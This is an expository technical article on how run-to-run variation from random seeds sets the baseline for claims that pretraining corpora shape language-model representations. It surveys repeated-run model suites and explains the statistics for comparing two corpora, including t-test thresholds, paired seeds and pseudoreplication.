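# Random-seed variation as the baseline for claims about how training data shape a model's representations

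## Runs, seeds and what counts as an effect of the data

Many studies ask how a language model's pretraining corpus, the body of text it learns from, shapes what the model represents internally. A run, meaning one complete training of a model from its initial weights, also depends on random choices, which are fixed by a number called the seed. Two runs on the same corpus with different seeds end with different weights, different activations and somewhat different predictions. The noise floor of a measurement is its spread across runs that differ only in seed. When models trained on two corpora differ on that measurement, the difference must clearly exceed the noise floor before researchers can attribute it to the text.

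Suppose a researcher trains one model on corpus A and another on corpus B, then fits a probe to each. A probe is a small classifier that tries to predict some property of the text, such as which words name people, from the model's internal activations. The probe is right 84 percent of the time on the A model and 82 percent on the B model. With only one model per corpus, the researcher can't tell whether a model learns more about names from corpus A, because any of several other factors could have produced the two-point gap. The two runs may have started from different weights, and they certainly went through their documents in different orders. The B text may have been an unlucky sample from a source that usually gives equally good results. The probe also adds noise, since it learns from a limited set of labelled examples.

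### What a seed sets, and why it matters so much

In most pretraining code, the seed determines the initial weights, the order of the data and, if the recipe includes dropout, which units are switched off at each step. It can also change the contents of the training sequences. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), a suite of repeated runs, used code that shuffles whole documents before packing them end to end into sequences of 2,049 tokens (the word pieces a model reads). A new seed therefore changes which documents are adjacent and where the cuts fall, so each run trains on sequences that appear in no other run.

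*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) measured how much the initial weights and the data order each contribute to variation in the final loss, the model's average prediction error. For a model with 300 million parameters trained on 200 million tokens, the standard deviation of the loss was 0.0076 across five runs that varied only the initial weights, 0.0072 across five that varied only the data order, and 0.0082 across five that varied both. If the two sources were independent and additive, varying both should have given about 0.0105. Five runs pin down a standard deviation only to within a third or so, so the shortfall proves little by itself, but it fits earlier findings that either source alone produces most of the total variation. In *Physics of Language Models* (2025), the benchmark accuracy of larger models, with 1.3 billion parameters, also varied substantially when only the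 initial weights changed and the data order was fixed.

The likely reason is that training amplifies small differences. Each update depends on the current weights, so two networks that differ slightly compute slightly different updates, and the difference feeds into the next step. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) describes an experiment that multiplied one randomly chosen weight by 1.001 at the start of training and kept everything else the same, including the seed. This change was enough to produce roughly the usual run-to-run variation. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) made two copies of an image classifier, perturbed one, and trained both on identical batches. Altering a single weight at the start led the copies to separate solutions, meaning that the loss rose along the straight line between their final weights.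 Perturbations of the same size had much less effect once training was half a percent complete. Kwok and colleagues tested language models only in fine-tuning, so applying the result to pretraining is an inference.

*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compares the next-token probabilities of language models with different seeds over the course of pretraining. After a uniform start, the runs quickly converged, then diverged sharply, then slowly reconverged. Larger models reconverged faster, and the smaller ones never did.

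Models with similar losses can have different internal representations. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) trained 278 six-layer Transformers on synthetic statements about the geometry of cities, changing only the initial weights and data order. The final losses all fell within a 5 percent band. Yang and Park then fine-tuned every model on a new task, computing angles between cities within one region, and tested it on angles across regions. Accuracy ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. To check that the internal representation was responsible, they trained two models that had generalized poorly to copy the layer-5 activations of a good one, and the accuracy of both rose to about 0.28 after fine-tuning. Training them to copy the good model's output probabilities instead did not improve their accuracy.

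Yang and Park also combined the initial weights from each of ten runs with the data orders from the others. *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020) had earlier used the same design for fine-tuning. A run's original score did not predict how well its initial weights would do with other data orders, or how well its data order would do with other initial weights. Good runs came from the combination of the two, so a researcher cannot solve the seed problem by picking a reliable set of initial weights and holding it fixed.

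The training recipe also affects how much a trained network depends on its initial weights. Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, varied the scale of the initial weights in image classifiers, rather than the seed. Under plain gradient descent with a low learning rate, test accuracy differed by 26.5 points between scales, although every network had fitted its training data. Under a well-tuned recipe, the difference disappeared. A noise floor measured under one recipe may therefore be wrong for another.

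The evidence that initial weights leave a lasting trace in language models is indirect. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) gave a teacher model a preference for an animal, had it generate sequences of numbers, and trained students on those numbers. They then counted the students whose preference was stronger than that of every control. Among Pythia models with 160 million parameters, the share was 47 percent when teacher and student had the same initial weights but different data orders, and 16 percent when they had the same data order but different initial weights. In a second family, OLMo, the share was 37 percent when teacher and student had the same initial weights but different corpora, the same as for pairs with nothing in common. Shared initial weights may therefore matter less when the corpora differ, though two families are limited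 evidence.

### Probes, dictionaries, heads and circuits

Researchers compare models with several instruments, each with its own noise floor. One is the probe, which can be as simple as a linear classifier on one layer. Van der Wal and colleagues used a probe that takes a learned weighted average of a token's activations over all layers and feeds it to a linear classifier, with a penalty on complicated solutions. Without such a restraint, a probe can learn to map even random activations to the right labels, and its accuracy then reveals little about the model.

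A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network, trained without labels, that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a learned list. The list often has many times more directions than the vector has dimensions. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises the use of many directions at once. The directions, known as features or latents, often correspond to something a person can describe, such as legal language or a particular city. An SAE also starts from random weights, so it adds a second seed to the model's own.

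An attention head is a part of the model itself that, at each position in a text, assigns weights to the earlier positions and copies information from them. Several heads that together carry out an identifiable computation form a circuit. The standard example is the induction circuit. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) describes it as a pair of heads, one that attends to the previous token and an induction head that uses that information to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it.

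### Artifact and procedure

*The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021), a release of 25 repeated runs of the language model BERT, distinguishes an artifact, which is one trained model, from the procedure used to train it. A procedure includes the architecture, data, initialisation scheme and objective, and it could produce many different models. Many questions concern only an artifact. For example, someone can find out whether a released model represents users' ages by studying that model alone. But the claim that corpus A teaches a model more about names than corpus B is about procedures, and training one model on each corpus gives a sample of only one per procedure. Testing those two models on more sentences measures them more precisely but does not increase the number of training runs.

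Running the recipe on corpus A with many seeds gives a distribution of the measurement, such as probe accuracy, and running it on corpus B gives another. The data effect is the difference between the two distributions when only the corpus changes. Most studies compare the averages, which is usually sensible but can miss effects that barely change the average. In Yang and Park's experiment, only 15 of 278 runs scored 0.30 or better. A different corpus could double the number of such runs while barely changing the average, and that would also be a data effect.

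*ReScraper* (2026) compares its method of cleaning web pages for pretraining with a competing method, UltraX. Five 400-million-parameter models trained on ReScraper's text averaged 0.1539 on the Core benchmark, with a standard deviation of 0.0039. Five trained on UltraX's text averaged 0.1416, with a standard deviation of 0.0036. The worst ReScraper run (0.1483) scored higher than the best UltraX run (0.1455). The gap between the averages is about three times the standard deviation across seeds, so a single pair of runs would probably have shown the right direction, although we only know this because the paper reports five runs for each method.

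### Three baselines for three claims

A corpus is usually a sample of billions of tokens from a larger source, and another draw would have contained different text. A researcher can keep the text and change the seed. Drawing a new sample from the same source is a larger change because it alters both the text and its order. Using a different source also changes the kind of text.

Each kind of variation is the baseline for a different claim. If the gap between A and B exceeds the spread across seeds on fixed text, the researcher can say that these two particular collections of documents have different effects. A claim about the sources themselves, such as that encyclopedias teach names better than web forums do, requires a gap larger than the spread across fresh samples from each source. Even then, the effect can't be credited to a specific property of the text, such as the share of educational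 pages, because the sources also differ in many other ways. For that, the gap must exceed the gaps found between sources that are alike in that property, or the researcher must vary the property within a single source.

Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, made all three changes in one study, although they measured benchmark accuracy rather than internal representations. For models of 3.33 billion parameters trained on random subsets of FineWeb-Edu, a web corpus filtered for educational content, the average score over seven benchmarks had a standard deviation of 0.09 points across seeds and 0.45 points across fresh samples. For models of 1.34 billion parameters, it was 0.41 points across seeds and 0.26 across samples. Each figure rests on only three runs, so the ratios between them are not very reliable. Still, anyone who had measured only seed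 variation in the larger model would have set the baseline for a claim about the data source five times too low.

The effect of changing the data source varied widely by benchmark. The 1.34-billion-parameter models trained on FineWeb-Edu and on DCLM, another filtered web corpus, differed by 0.27 points on the seven-benchmark average, well inside the seed spread. On LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, DCLM led by 13.4 points, and neither corpus had a seed deviation above 0.42. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the seed deviation on FineWeb-Edu alone was 3.0 points. The two-point gap from the opening example would therefore be within ordinary seed variation on BoolQ but clearly a real effect on LAMBADA, so researchers can't rely on a general figure for the noise floor.

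Kim and colleagues test the effect of vocabulary by filtering documents within each source. They do not attribute the differences between sources to vocabulary, since the sources also differ in genre and curation.

A run on corpus B can start from the same initial weights as a run on corpus A, but it can't go through the same sequence of text, because the documents are different. Every corpus comparison therefore includes a change in data order, which a baseline that varies only the initial weights leaves out. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, this omission would have made little difference, giving a floor of 0.0076 instead of the correct 0.0082. But those figures are for loss, and the difference may not be as small for a probe or an attention head.

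### Why units have no fixed identity

Comparing two models number by number, for example neuron 17 in one run with neuron 17 in the other, fails because many different settings of the weights compute the same function.

Reordering the hidden units of a neural network layer doesn't change its output, provided the weights are reordered to match. Suppose the layer computes W₂σ(W₁x), where σ is a nonlinear function applied to each hidden unit separately, and P is a matrix that reorders the units. Replacing W₁ by PW₁ and W₂ by W₂Pᵀ leaves the output unchanged, because σ(PW₁x) = Pσ(W₁x) and PᵀP = I. Training doesn't favour any ordering either, because every unit draws its initial weights from the same distribution and follows the same update rule. So if two runs use independent seeds, neuron 17 in one is no more likely to correspond to neuron 17 in the other than to neuron 400. Trott makes the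 same point about attention heads, whose position within a layer is arbitrary.

The residual stream, the running vector to which every layer of a Transformer adds its output, allows still more freedom than neurons behind a nonlinearity, which can only be reordered. Once the per-coordinate scaling in the normalisation steps has been moved into the neighbouring matrices, multiplying every matrix that writes into the stream by a rotation Q, and every matrix that reads from it by Qᵀ, mixes the stream's coordinates without changing the function the network computes. Rotation can still affect training, because common optimisers such as Adam rescale each coordinate separately, which can make some coordinates special in practice.

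Comparisons between runs have to work even when one run's activations are rotated, or its neurons reordered, relative to the other's. Linear probes meet this requirement if the researcher fits a new one to each run, because rotating the activations only rotates the best probe's weights. A probe trained on one run generally fails on another, even if both models encode the same information. Representational similarity measures, which score how alike two sets of activations are for the same inputs, often use inner products between activation vectors, which rotation doesn't change. To compare individual neurons or SAE features, the researcher first has to search for matching pairs across runs.

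Neuron order does not seem to account for all of the difference between runs. Kwok and colleagues looked for a reordering of neurons that would bring their diverged copies back together, but none they found lowered the loss between them. A better search might succeed, and these were image classifiers that started from the same weights. But the copies' activations also differed on a similarity measure that ignores neuron order, which suggests that they learned partly different things from identical data.

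## The suites of models trained many times on the same data

Repeating a pretraining run takes as much compute as the first run and doesn't produce a better model, so few groups do it. Each of the 25 runs in the MultiBERTs suite used 16 of Google's TPU chips for about four and a half days. But once a suite is public, anyone can apply a new probe or similarity measure to every run in it and get a noise floor for that training recipe and corpus.

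### What the suites contain

Sellam and colleagues trained the MultiBERTs, a set of 25 BERT models, on English Wikipedia and a collection of books. BERT models read text in both directions and learn to fill in hidden words. All the runs used the same architecture and text and lasted two million steps, but they differed in their initial weights and in the order of the training examples. For five of the runs, the release also includes 28 intermediate checkpoints (snapshots of the weights during training).

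PolyPythias covers models that predict the next token, as current chatbots do. Van der Wal and colleagues started from Pythia, a family of models trained on the Pile, an English collection of 300 billion tokens. Pythia had one run at each size, and they added nine more at each of five sizes. Every run has 154 checkpoints, closely spaced at the start of training and then every thousand steps. The release includes the shuffled text for each seed, so a researcher can look up which text a run was trained on before any checkpoint.

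Van der Wal and colleagues also describe two earlier efforts. The Mistral project published ten runs of GPT-2. Madaan and colleagues trained ten models with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 architecture, far larger than any model in the public suites, but had not released them when the PolyPythias paper appeared.

| Suite | Trained by | Fixed | Varied | Released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiBERTs (2021) | Sellam and colleagues | BERT-Base, 12 layers; books and Wikipedia; 2 million steps | Initial weights and data order | 25 final models, plus 140 intermediate checkpoints from 5 of the runs |
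| Mistral GPT-2 (2021) | Karamcheti and colleagues | GPT-2 at 124M and 355M parameters | Seed | 10 runs in all, with 600 intermediate checkpoints each |
| Llama-2-7B runs (2024) | Madaan and colleagues | Llama 2 at 7B parameters; 210 billion tokens | Seed | Nothing as of 2025 (10 runs) |
| PolyPythias (2025) | van der Wal and colleagues | Pythia at 14M, 31M, 70M, 160M and 410M parameters; the Pile; 143,000 steps | Initial weights and the make-up of every batch | 10 runs per size, 154 checkpoints per run, the shuffled data |
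| PolyPythias, extra 160M runs (2025) | van der Wal and colleagues | Pythia at 160M parameters; the Pile | Only the data in 3 runs, only the initial weights in 3 others | 6 further models |

More repeated runs have appeared since. In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) compared seeds within the public families Pythia, Delphi and DataDecide. (DataDecide also varies the corpus, so it belongs with the experiments that do.) They also trained small character-level models of their own. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) repeated its most important comparison at 3 billion parameters with three seeds per method.

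### Stable accuracy, unstable answers

Van der Wal and colleagues scored their models on eight benchmarks and found that accuracy at a given size was mostly consistent across seeds. On four of the benchmarks, however, models of every size did no better than chance, so their scores would be about the same across seeds anyway. The consistency is more informative on the other four, which are ARC-Easy and SciQ (science questions), PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) and LAMBADA.

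Two runs with the same accuracy can still answer different questions correctly. To measure this, the PolyPythias study compared each run's answers with those of seed 0, using Cohen's kappa. Kappa corrects the raw rate of agreement for the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means identical answers and 0 means no more agreement than chance. In PolyPythias, kappa peaked at about 0.7 early in training, around step 1,000, then fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that the models were all choosing the same wrong default answers at the early peak, so it probably doesn't reflect shared knowledge.

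If the questions have four options and a model picks each equally often, chance agreement is 25 percent, and a kappa of 0.5 means that two runs agree on 62.5 percent of the questions. They give different answers to the other 37.5 percent, even though they have the same training text, architecture and accuracy. The runs still have a good deal in common, since kappa would be only about 0.11 if each were right on a random half of the questions, independently of the other, and spread its errors evenly across the wrong options.

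Two models trained on the same corpus with different random seeds would produce a long list of facts that one gets right and the other gets wrong. If a model trained on corpus A gets facts right that a model trained on corpus B gets wrong, a list of those facts is therefore not enough to show that the corpora caused the differences.

Accuracy looks less stable when the effect under study is small. *Physics of Language Models* reports that chance differences between runs shift benchmark accuracy by 2 to 4 percent for models with 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens. Papers on new architectures often claim gains of about 2 percent at that scale. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* tested whether training on artificial data first helps a model. The three 3-billion-parameter runs without artificial data differed by 1.6 points on BLiMP,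 which tests whether a model prefers grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones. The estimated benefit of the artificial data ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points depending on the seed, so a single pair of runs could have suggested that the data helped or that it hurt. The gains were large with every seed on LAMBADA and on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model chooses plausible continuations.

Runs also differ more on material unlike their training data. Sellam and colleagues fine-tuned the MultiBERTs to judge whether one sentence follows from another. On ordinary test sentences, two models agreed on 93.6 percent of cases if they came from the same pretraining run and 90.1 percent if they came from different ones. On HANS, a test designed to detect reliance on shortcuts such as shared words, the gap was larger. In cases where the shortcut gives the wrong answer, agreement was 88.3 percent within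 a pretraining run and 81.9 percent between runs, and accuracy varied by nearly 20 points across pretraining seeds. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues likewise found that language models disagreed more on chess games, chemical formulas, music notation and formal proofs than on web text.

A noise floor measured on familiar text is therefore probably too low for unfamiliar text. When researchers compare two corpora, the same test sentences may be familiar to the models trained on corpus A but not to those trained on corpus B. The two groups could have different noise floors, so a researcher would have to measure both.

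### Two bad runs among ten

Two PolyPythias runs, the 410M models with seeds 3 and 4, show sudden spikes in training loss and sharp drops in accuracy. Van der Wal and colleagues found them by standardising the accuracies of the ten runs on each task and flagging any run more than two standard deviations from the mean. No other run in the suite met that criterion.

Their paper lets us estimate roughly how much these runs matter. For each 410M run, it gives one number from a regression of average standardised accuracy on a summary of the run's training history. The paper calls these numbers coefficients, but they are probably the fitted accuracies, because they sum to zero and their variance almost equals that of the accuracies. Eight of the numbers lie between 0.29 and 0.49. The other two are −0.57 for seed 3 and −2.80 for seed 4.

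The standard deviation of all ten numbers is 1.03. It falls to 0.34 without seed 4 and to 0.07 with both outliers removed. The true drop must be less than fifteenfold, because fitted values leave out some of the real scatter among the eight normal runs. But the regression accounts for 99 percent of the variance, so the missing scatter is limited. Even on the least favourable assumption, the two outliers make the spread about five times larger.

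The estimated noise floor depends heavily on which runs a researcher uses. Someone who picked three of the ten 410M runs at random would have a 47 percent chance of missing both outliers and so reporting a very small floor, while someone whose sample included seed 4 would report a very large one. Fehlauer and colleagues used only seeds 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 to save computation, so their 410M results include one of the two outliers, which appears in four of their ten pairs.

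Van der Wal and colleagues plot the median accuracy and the interquartile range, which covers the middle half of the runs. Two low runs out of ten barely affect either, so the plots make the 410M models look steadier than a standard deviation would. The two-standard-deviation rule can also miss bad runs, because a bad run inflates the standard deviation used to judge it. In a group of ten, two runs can't both be more than two standard deviations below the mean on the same task, however badly they fail, so the rule can flag both only if they fall that low on different tasks.

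Whether the noise floor should include failed runs depends on the training procedure. If a laboratory would notice a loss spike and restart the run, restarting is part of its procedure, and the eight good runs describe the outcome better. If nobody would intervene, the noise floor should include the failures. Either way, the researcher should choose the rule before seeing the results and apply it to both corpora. The failure rate is also very uncertain, because two failures in ten runs are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3 to 56 percent.

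Early detection would make such a rule cheaper to apply, but it doesn't work yet. Van der Wal and colleagues fitted a statistical model that sorts checkpoints into five states according to properties of the weights, such as their average size and variance. The two bad runs departed from the usual sequence of states long before their accuracy fell. But the method needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps to predict a run's final accuracy reliably, and by then most of the training budget has been spent.

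### Which words the runs disagree about

Benchmark answers are a coarse measure, because a model's probabilities can change a lot without changing its choice. Fehlauer and colleagues compared the full probability distributions that different PolyPythias runs assign to the next token. For each context they computed the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(s) log [p(s) / q(s)],

where p and q are the two runs' distributions and the sum runs over every possible next token s. It is zero if the runs make identical predictions and grows as they move apart. They averaged it over pairs of runs and over 4,662 tokens of held-out text from the Pile.

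The phases of convergence and divergence described earlier show why agreement between runs need not mean that they have learned the same thing. Until about step 16, the models agree because they all assign nearly equal probability to every token. By step 256 they agree more closely, because they have all learned how common each word is and still mostly ignore the context. They move apart once they begin to use the context, even though every run's predictions keep improving. They start to converge again around step 2,000, about when they begin to benefit from long contexts, a change researchers associate with induction heads. Fehlauer and colleagues suggest that these heads may stabilise training, though the only evidence is that the two changes coincide.

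By the end of training, runs agree well on frequent words and on function words such as "the" and "of", but less on nouns, verbs and adjectives. On rare tokens, they disagree more than they did before training began. Studies of training data tend to focus on content words and rare tokens, because two corpora differ most in their names, technical terms and facts. An average over all tokens would understate the noise floor for such a study.

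Larger models agree more across runs, but agreement rises slowly with size. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured disagreement as the amount by which pooling the predictions of several runs lowered the loss below the single runs' average. If the runs all made the same predictions, pooling would not lower the loss. In the families that differ only by seed, this reduction shrank in proportion to N^−γ, where N is the number of parameters and γ lay between about 0.14 and 0.20 for the public models. A model ten times larger would therefore show only 27 to 37 percent less disagreement. One reason is that the hardest tokens account for a growing share of the disagreement, and larger models resolve them slowly.

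### Initial weights against data order

It would help to know whether the initial weights or the data order causes more of the variation between runs. If the initial weights caused most of it, researchers could start every run from the same weights and have a much lower noise floor.

The evidence suggests that this would not help much. Varying either factor alone produced most of the spread in loss in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, and changing only the initial weights changed benchmark scores in *Physics of Language Models*. Apparently either factor can make runs diverge, and once they have diverged, varying the other adds little variation.

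Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that runs with different initial weights disagreed only about 4 percent more, on average, if their data order differed too. When *Pre-training under infinite compute* pooled the predictions of several runs, varying either the initial weights or the data order alone gave most of the benefit of varying both. Varying the data order helped somewhat more.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also trained one model part of the way, made copies, and finished training each copy on the remaining data in a different order. The copies share their initial weights and early training, so only the later data order can make them differ. Sharing training reduces the normal disagreement by a fraction of 0.857 × (b/T)^0.445, where b/T is the fraction of training that the copies share. If the copies split after the first 0.5 percent of training, the formula gives a reduction of only 8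 percent, so later data order alone can produce nearly all of the usual variation. If they split halfway through, the reduction is 63 percent. A noise floor estimated from copies that branched late would therefore be much too low, even though branching late produces several runs for little more compute than one. The formula comes from small character-level models, and its constants may not hold for others.

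All of these results concern how far apart runs end up. Initial weights and data order may still affect a model differently, as the experiment by Tang and colleagues on animal preferences suggested for Pythia. Initial weights could have a distinct effect on a model's internal representations and yet contribute no more than data order to the spread in loss, so researchers can't tell from loss or accuracy alone whether the two factors affect representations differently.

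Three of the six extra PolyPythias runs at 160M parameters change only the data order and the other three change only the initial weights, so a researcher could compute any representational measure separately for each factor. Van der Wal and colleagues list these models in their release but don't analyse them. With three runs per factor, a researcher could detect only a large difference between the effects of the two factors.

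### How far the suites can be trusted as a baseline

The largest models in the two main suites are small. PolyPythias stops at 410 million parameters, and van der Wal and colleagues say they chose more seeds and checkpoints over larger models because of the cost. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured how much less the predictions of models trained with different seeds disagree as the models grow. If that trend continues, 7-billion-parameter models would disagree about 57 to 67 percent as much as 410-million-parameter models. This extrapolation is about predictions, so it may not apply to neurons or attention heads. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues call for larger sets of repeated runs to check the trend.

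Each suite also uses a particular training recipe, and small changes to a recipe can matter. When Sellam and colleagues compared the MultiBERTs with the original BERT, the original fell within their range on most tasks. But it beat all 25 at recognising duplicate questions and did worse than all 25 at finding answers in a passage. The MultiBERTs used a newer copy of the text, longer sequences early in training and more steps. If differences like these can push a model outside the range of 25 seeds, a study that trains its own models can't safely take its estimate of seed variation from a public suite whose recipe is merely similar.

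MultiBERTs and PolyPythias each use a single corpus, so they show how much runs vary on that corpus but not whether runs would vary as much on another. All the runs in each suite also draw on the same collection of documents, so neither suite gives a baseline for claims about a source of text.

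## The statistics of comparing two corpora

Repeated runs on one corpus show how much results vary between seeds. To judge a difference between the average results on two corpora, a researcher also has to work out how large a difference that variation would produce by chance, which depends on the number of runs in each average.

### Run variation and test-item error

Suppose a researcher trains n models on each corpus and measures one number for each model, such as probe accuracy. The score of run s on corpus c is

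y(c, s) = μ(c) + a(c, s) + e(c, s).

Here μ(c) is the recipe's average score on corpus c over all possible seeds, a(c, s) is the run's deviation from that average, and e(c, s) is the error from testing on a limited number of items. The researcher wants to know μ(A) − μ(B).

Let σ² be the variance of the run deviations and v the variance of the item error, both the same for the two corpora. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, show that if every run has its own random sample of test items, the difference between the two averages has variance

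2(σ² + v) / n.

Adding test items shrinks v roughly in proportion to their number, but it doesn't change σ². Only more runs can reduce the first term.

In the opening example, a probe was right 84 percent of the time on the A model and 82 percent on the B model. With 1,000 test items, an accuracy of 84 percent has an item error of about 1.16 points. If the standard deviation across seeds is 1 point, the gap between two single runs has a standard deviation of 2.17 points. This falls to 1.51 with 10,000 items and 1.42 with 100,000, but more items cannot bring it below 1.41, which is √2 times the seed standard deviation. Refitting the probe on fresh labelled examples doesn't reduce the seed variation either, because it averages away only the probe's own noise.

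The error bars in papers usually cover only the error from sampling test questions. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reran one fine-tuning recipe with new seeds and found that the variance from training was about twice the variance from sampling test questions.

Researchers usually test every run on the same items. A hard item lowers all the scores, and this shared part of the error cancels when they subtract one average from the other. Knopov and Shvai examined the 25 MultiBERTs after fine-tuning on SST-2, a test of whether a sentence is positive or negative. On 82 percent of the items, all 25 runs gave the right answer. The textbook formula for item error gave 3.6 times the variance they observed between runs. With a shared test set, the observed spread already includes any remaining item error, so researchers should use that spread alone, without adding v.

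Item error doesn't cancel when the test happens to include many names that are common in corpus A and rare in corpus B, because every A run benefits. More runs won't reduce this error, and the spread between runs doesn't reflect it. A larger random sample of items will reduce it, but only for the population the items come from, so a second benchmark could still favour corpus B. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), which compares two kinds of game-playing agent over 30 shared seeds, estimates separate variances for seeds, game maps, combinations of seed and map, and repeated evaluations. Researchers can use estimates like these to decide whether to use additional compute for more runs or more test items.

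### How large a gap must be

If the seed standard deviation is 1 point and the test set is large enough to ignore item error, the gap between two corpora with one run each has a standard deviation of √(1² + 1²) = 1.41 points. If the corpora are equivalent, 95 percent of gaps will lie within 1.96 × 1.41 = 2.8 points of zero, so a gap of up to about 2.8 points is unremarkable. A gap of 2 points or more in either direction, like the one in the opening example, would occur about one time in six.

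This calculation takes the standard deviation as known, and a single pair of runs can't supply it. The usual estimate for one corpus is

s² = Σ(y − ȳ)² / (n − 1),

which is zero divided by zero when n = 1. The gap between the two runs doesn't help either, because it mixes the effect of the corpus with both run deviations. The researcher has to train more models or borrow an estimate from a suite, with the risk that its recipe differs in some way that matters. Repetition is still rare for larger models. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026), which mostly uses three seeds, names two recent comparisons of training methods at 1 to 8 billion parameters that have one run per method.

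With several runs per corpus, the researcher can estimate s from the runs themselves and use a t-test. The gap is significant at the 5 percent level if it exceeds

t × s × √(2/n),

where t is the 97.5th percentile of Student's t distribution with 2(n − 1) degrees of freedom. This number is larger than 1.96 because s is itself uncertain, and the excess is large when there are few runs.

| Runs per corpus | t | Gap needed when s = 1 point |
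|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.303 | 4.30 |
| 3 | 2.776 | 2.27 |
| 5 | 2.306 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 2.101 | 0.94 |
| 25 | 2.011 | 0.57 |

The gap between two corpora must reach 4.3 points to be significant with two runs per corpus, but only 2.8 points with one run per corpus if the standard deviation is already known. Four runs give a very imprecise estimate of the standard deviation, so a good external estimate is more useful than a second run per corpus.

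The thresholds apply to the observed gap, which is about as likely to fall below the true gap as above it. A true gap of 1.46 points would therefore pass the five-run test only about half the time. For an 80 percent chance of detection, the true gap has to be about 2.0 points with five runs per corpus, 1.3 with ten and 0.8 with 25.

If a researcher has ten runs on corpus A but only one on corpus B, the threshold is 2.262 × √(1 + 1/10) = 2.4 points, assuming B runs vary as much as A runs. The researcher cannot check that assumption with one B run, and Sellam and colleagues advise reading such comparisons conservatively.

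The t-test also assumes that the run averages are roughly normally distributed. Welch's version allows the two corpora to have different spreads, but no version works well when the outcomes have two peaks or runs occasionally fail. If one run in ten fails, a set of five runs will include no failures 59 percent of the time, and the researcher will then underestimate the spread without knowing it.

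### Runs that share a seed

In a paired design, each run on corpus A has a partner on corpus B with the same seed or starting checkpoint. The researcher subtracts the scores within each pair and averages the differences. If the partners' scores have correlation ρ, this average has variance

2σ²(1 − ρ) / n.

If the correlation within pairs is 0.6, each difference has a standard deviation of √0.8 = 0.89 points. With five pairs, the threshold is 2.776 × 0.89 / √5 = 1.11 points, compared with 1.46 for five unpaired runs per corpus.

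Pairing ten separate runs into five pairs reduces the degrees of freedom from 8 to 4. If the correlation between paired runs is zero, the paired threshold is 1.76 points, which is higher than the unpaired threshold. With five pairs, the correlation has to exceed about 0.31 before the paired test has the lower threshold.

Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, found correlations between 0.68 and 0.99 in an economic simulation run with and without a basic income. Each seed seemed to lead to the same kind of tax policy in both versions. It is uncertain whether two corpora would produce a correlation that high. Language models trained from scratch on different corpora share much less, because they can't share a data order, and Yang and Park found that a run's initial weights alone did not predict how well it would do. Models that continue training from the same checkpoint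 should be more alike, and this stronger form of pairing is what Sellam and colleagues mean by a paired study.

Knopov and Shvai measured correlations between MultiBERTs runs that shared a pretraining seed but differed in learning rate or training length, and found values from −0.51 to +0.80. Both extremes come from only five pairs, so either could reflect a true correlation of zero. If the correlation is negative, the differences between paired runs vary more than an unpaired test assumes, so that test would understate the uncertainty. Researchers who have matched runs by seed should therefore analyse them as pairs, even if the unpaired test has the lower threshold.

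### Pseudoreplication

A model contains many heads, neurons and layers, and a researcher can test it on thousands of sentences, but all of the results are repeated measurements of one model. Treating them as independent repetitions of the experiment is what statisticians call pseudoreplication.

The relevant sample size is the number of experimental units. *Experimental Designs for Preclinical Neuroscience Experiments* defines an experimental unit as the smallest entity to which a researcher can independently assign a treatment. In a corpus comparison, the treatment is the corpus and the experimental unit is the whole training run, because a researcher can't train one attention head on corpus A and another head in the same model on corpus B.

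*The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies* (Lazic, 2010) gives an example with two rats from a population whose true average is 50. Each rat is measured ten times, and a test that treats all 20 measurements as independent puts the population average between 32.9 and 40.2, with a p-value below one in a million. If the researcher first averages each rat's ten measurements, the interval runs from −46 to 119. Taking more measurements on the same two rats would narrow the wrong interval further without telling the researcher anything more about other rats.

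Lazic also reports how often the error produces false findings. If two groups of ten measurements have a correlation of 0.30 within each group, a standard test finds a significant difference 37 percent of the time when there is none. Comparing ten heads from one A model with ten heads from one B model would produce false findings at the same rate if heads from the same model were that strongly correlated. With 144 heads per model, as in BERT-Base, the same calculation gives about 80 percent.

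Biologists have known about pseudoreplication for decades and still commit it. In *What exactly is 'N' in cell culture and animal experiments?*, Lazic, Clarke-Williams and Munafò (2018) surveyed experiments that treated parent animals and measured the offspring. Only 22 percent replicated the right unit, and 46 percent had pseudoreplication. Treating a parent and measuring its offspring resembles changing a model's corpus and examining its heads or features. In *A Bayesian predictive approach for dealing with pseudoreplication*, Lazic, Mellor and colleagues (2020) point out that researchers may resist the correct analysis when their hypothesis is about the offspring rather than the parents. Researchers who study attention heads may be similarly reluctant to count models instead of heads.

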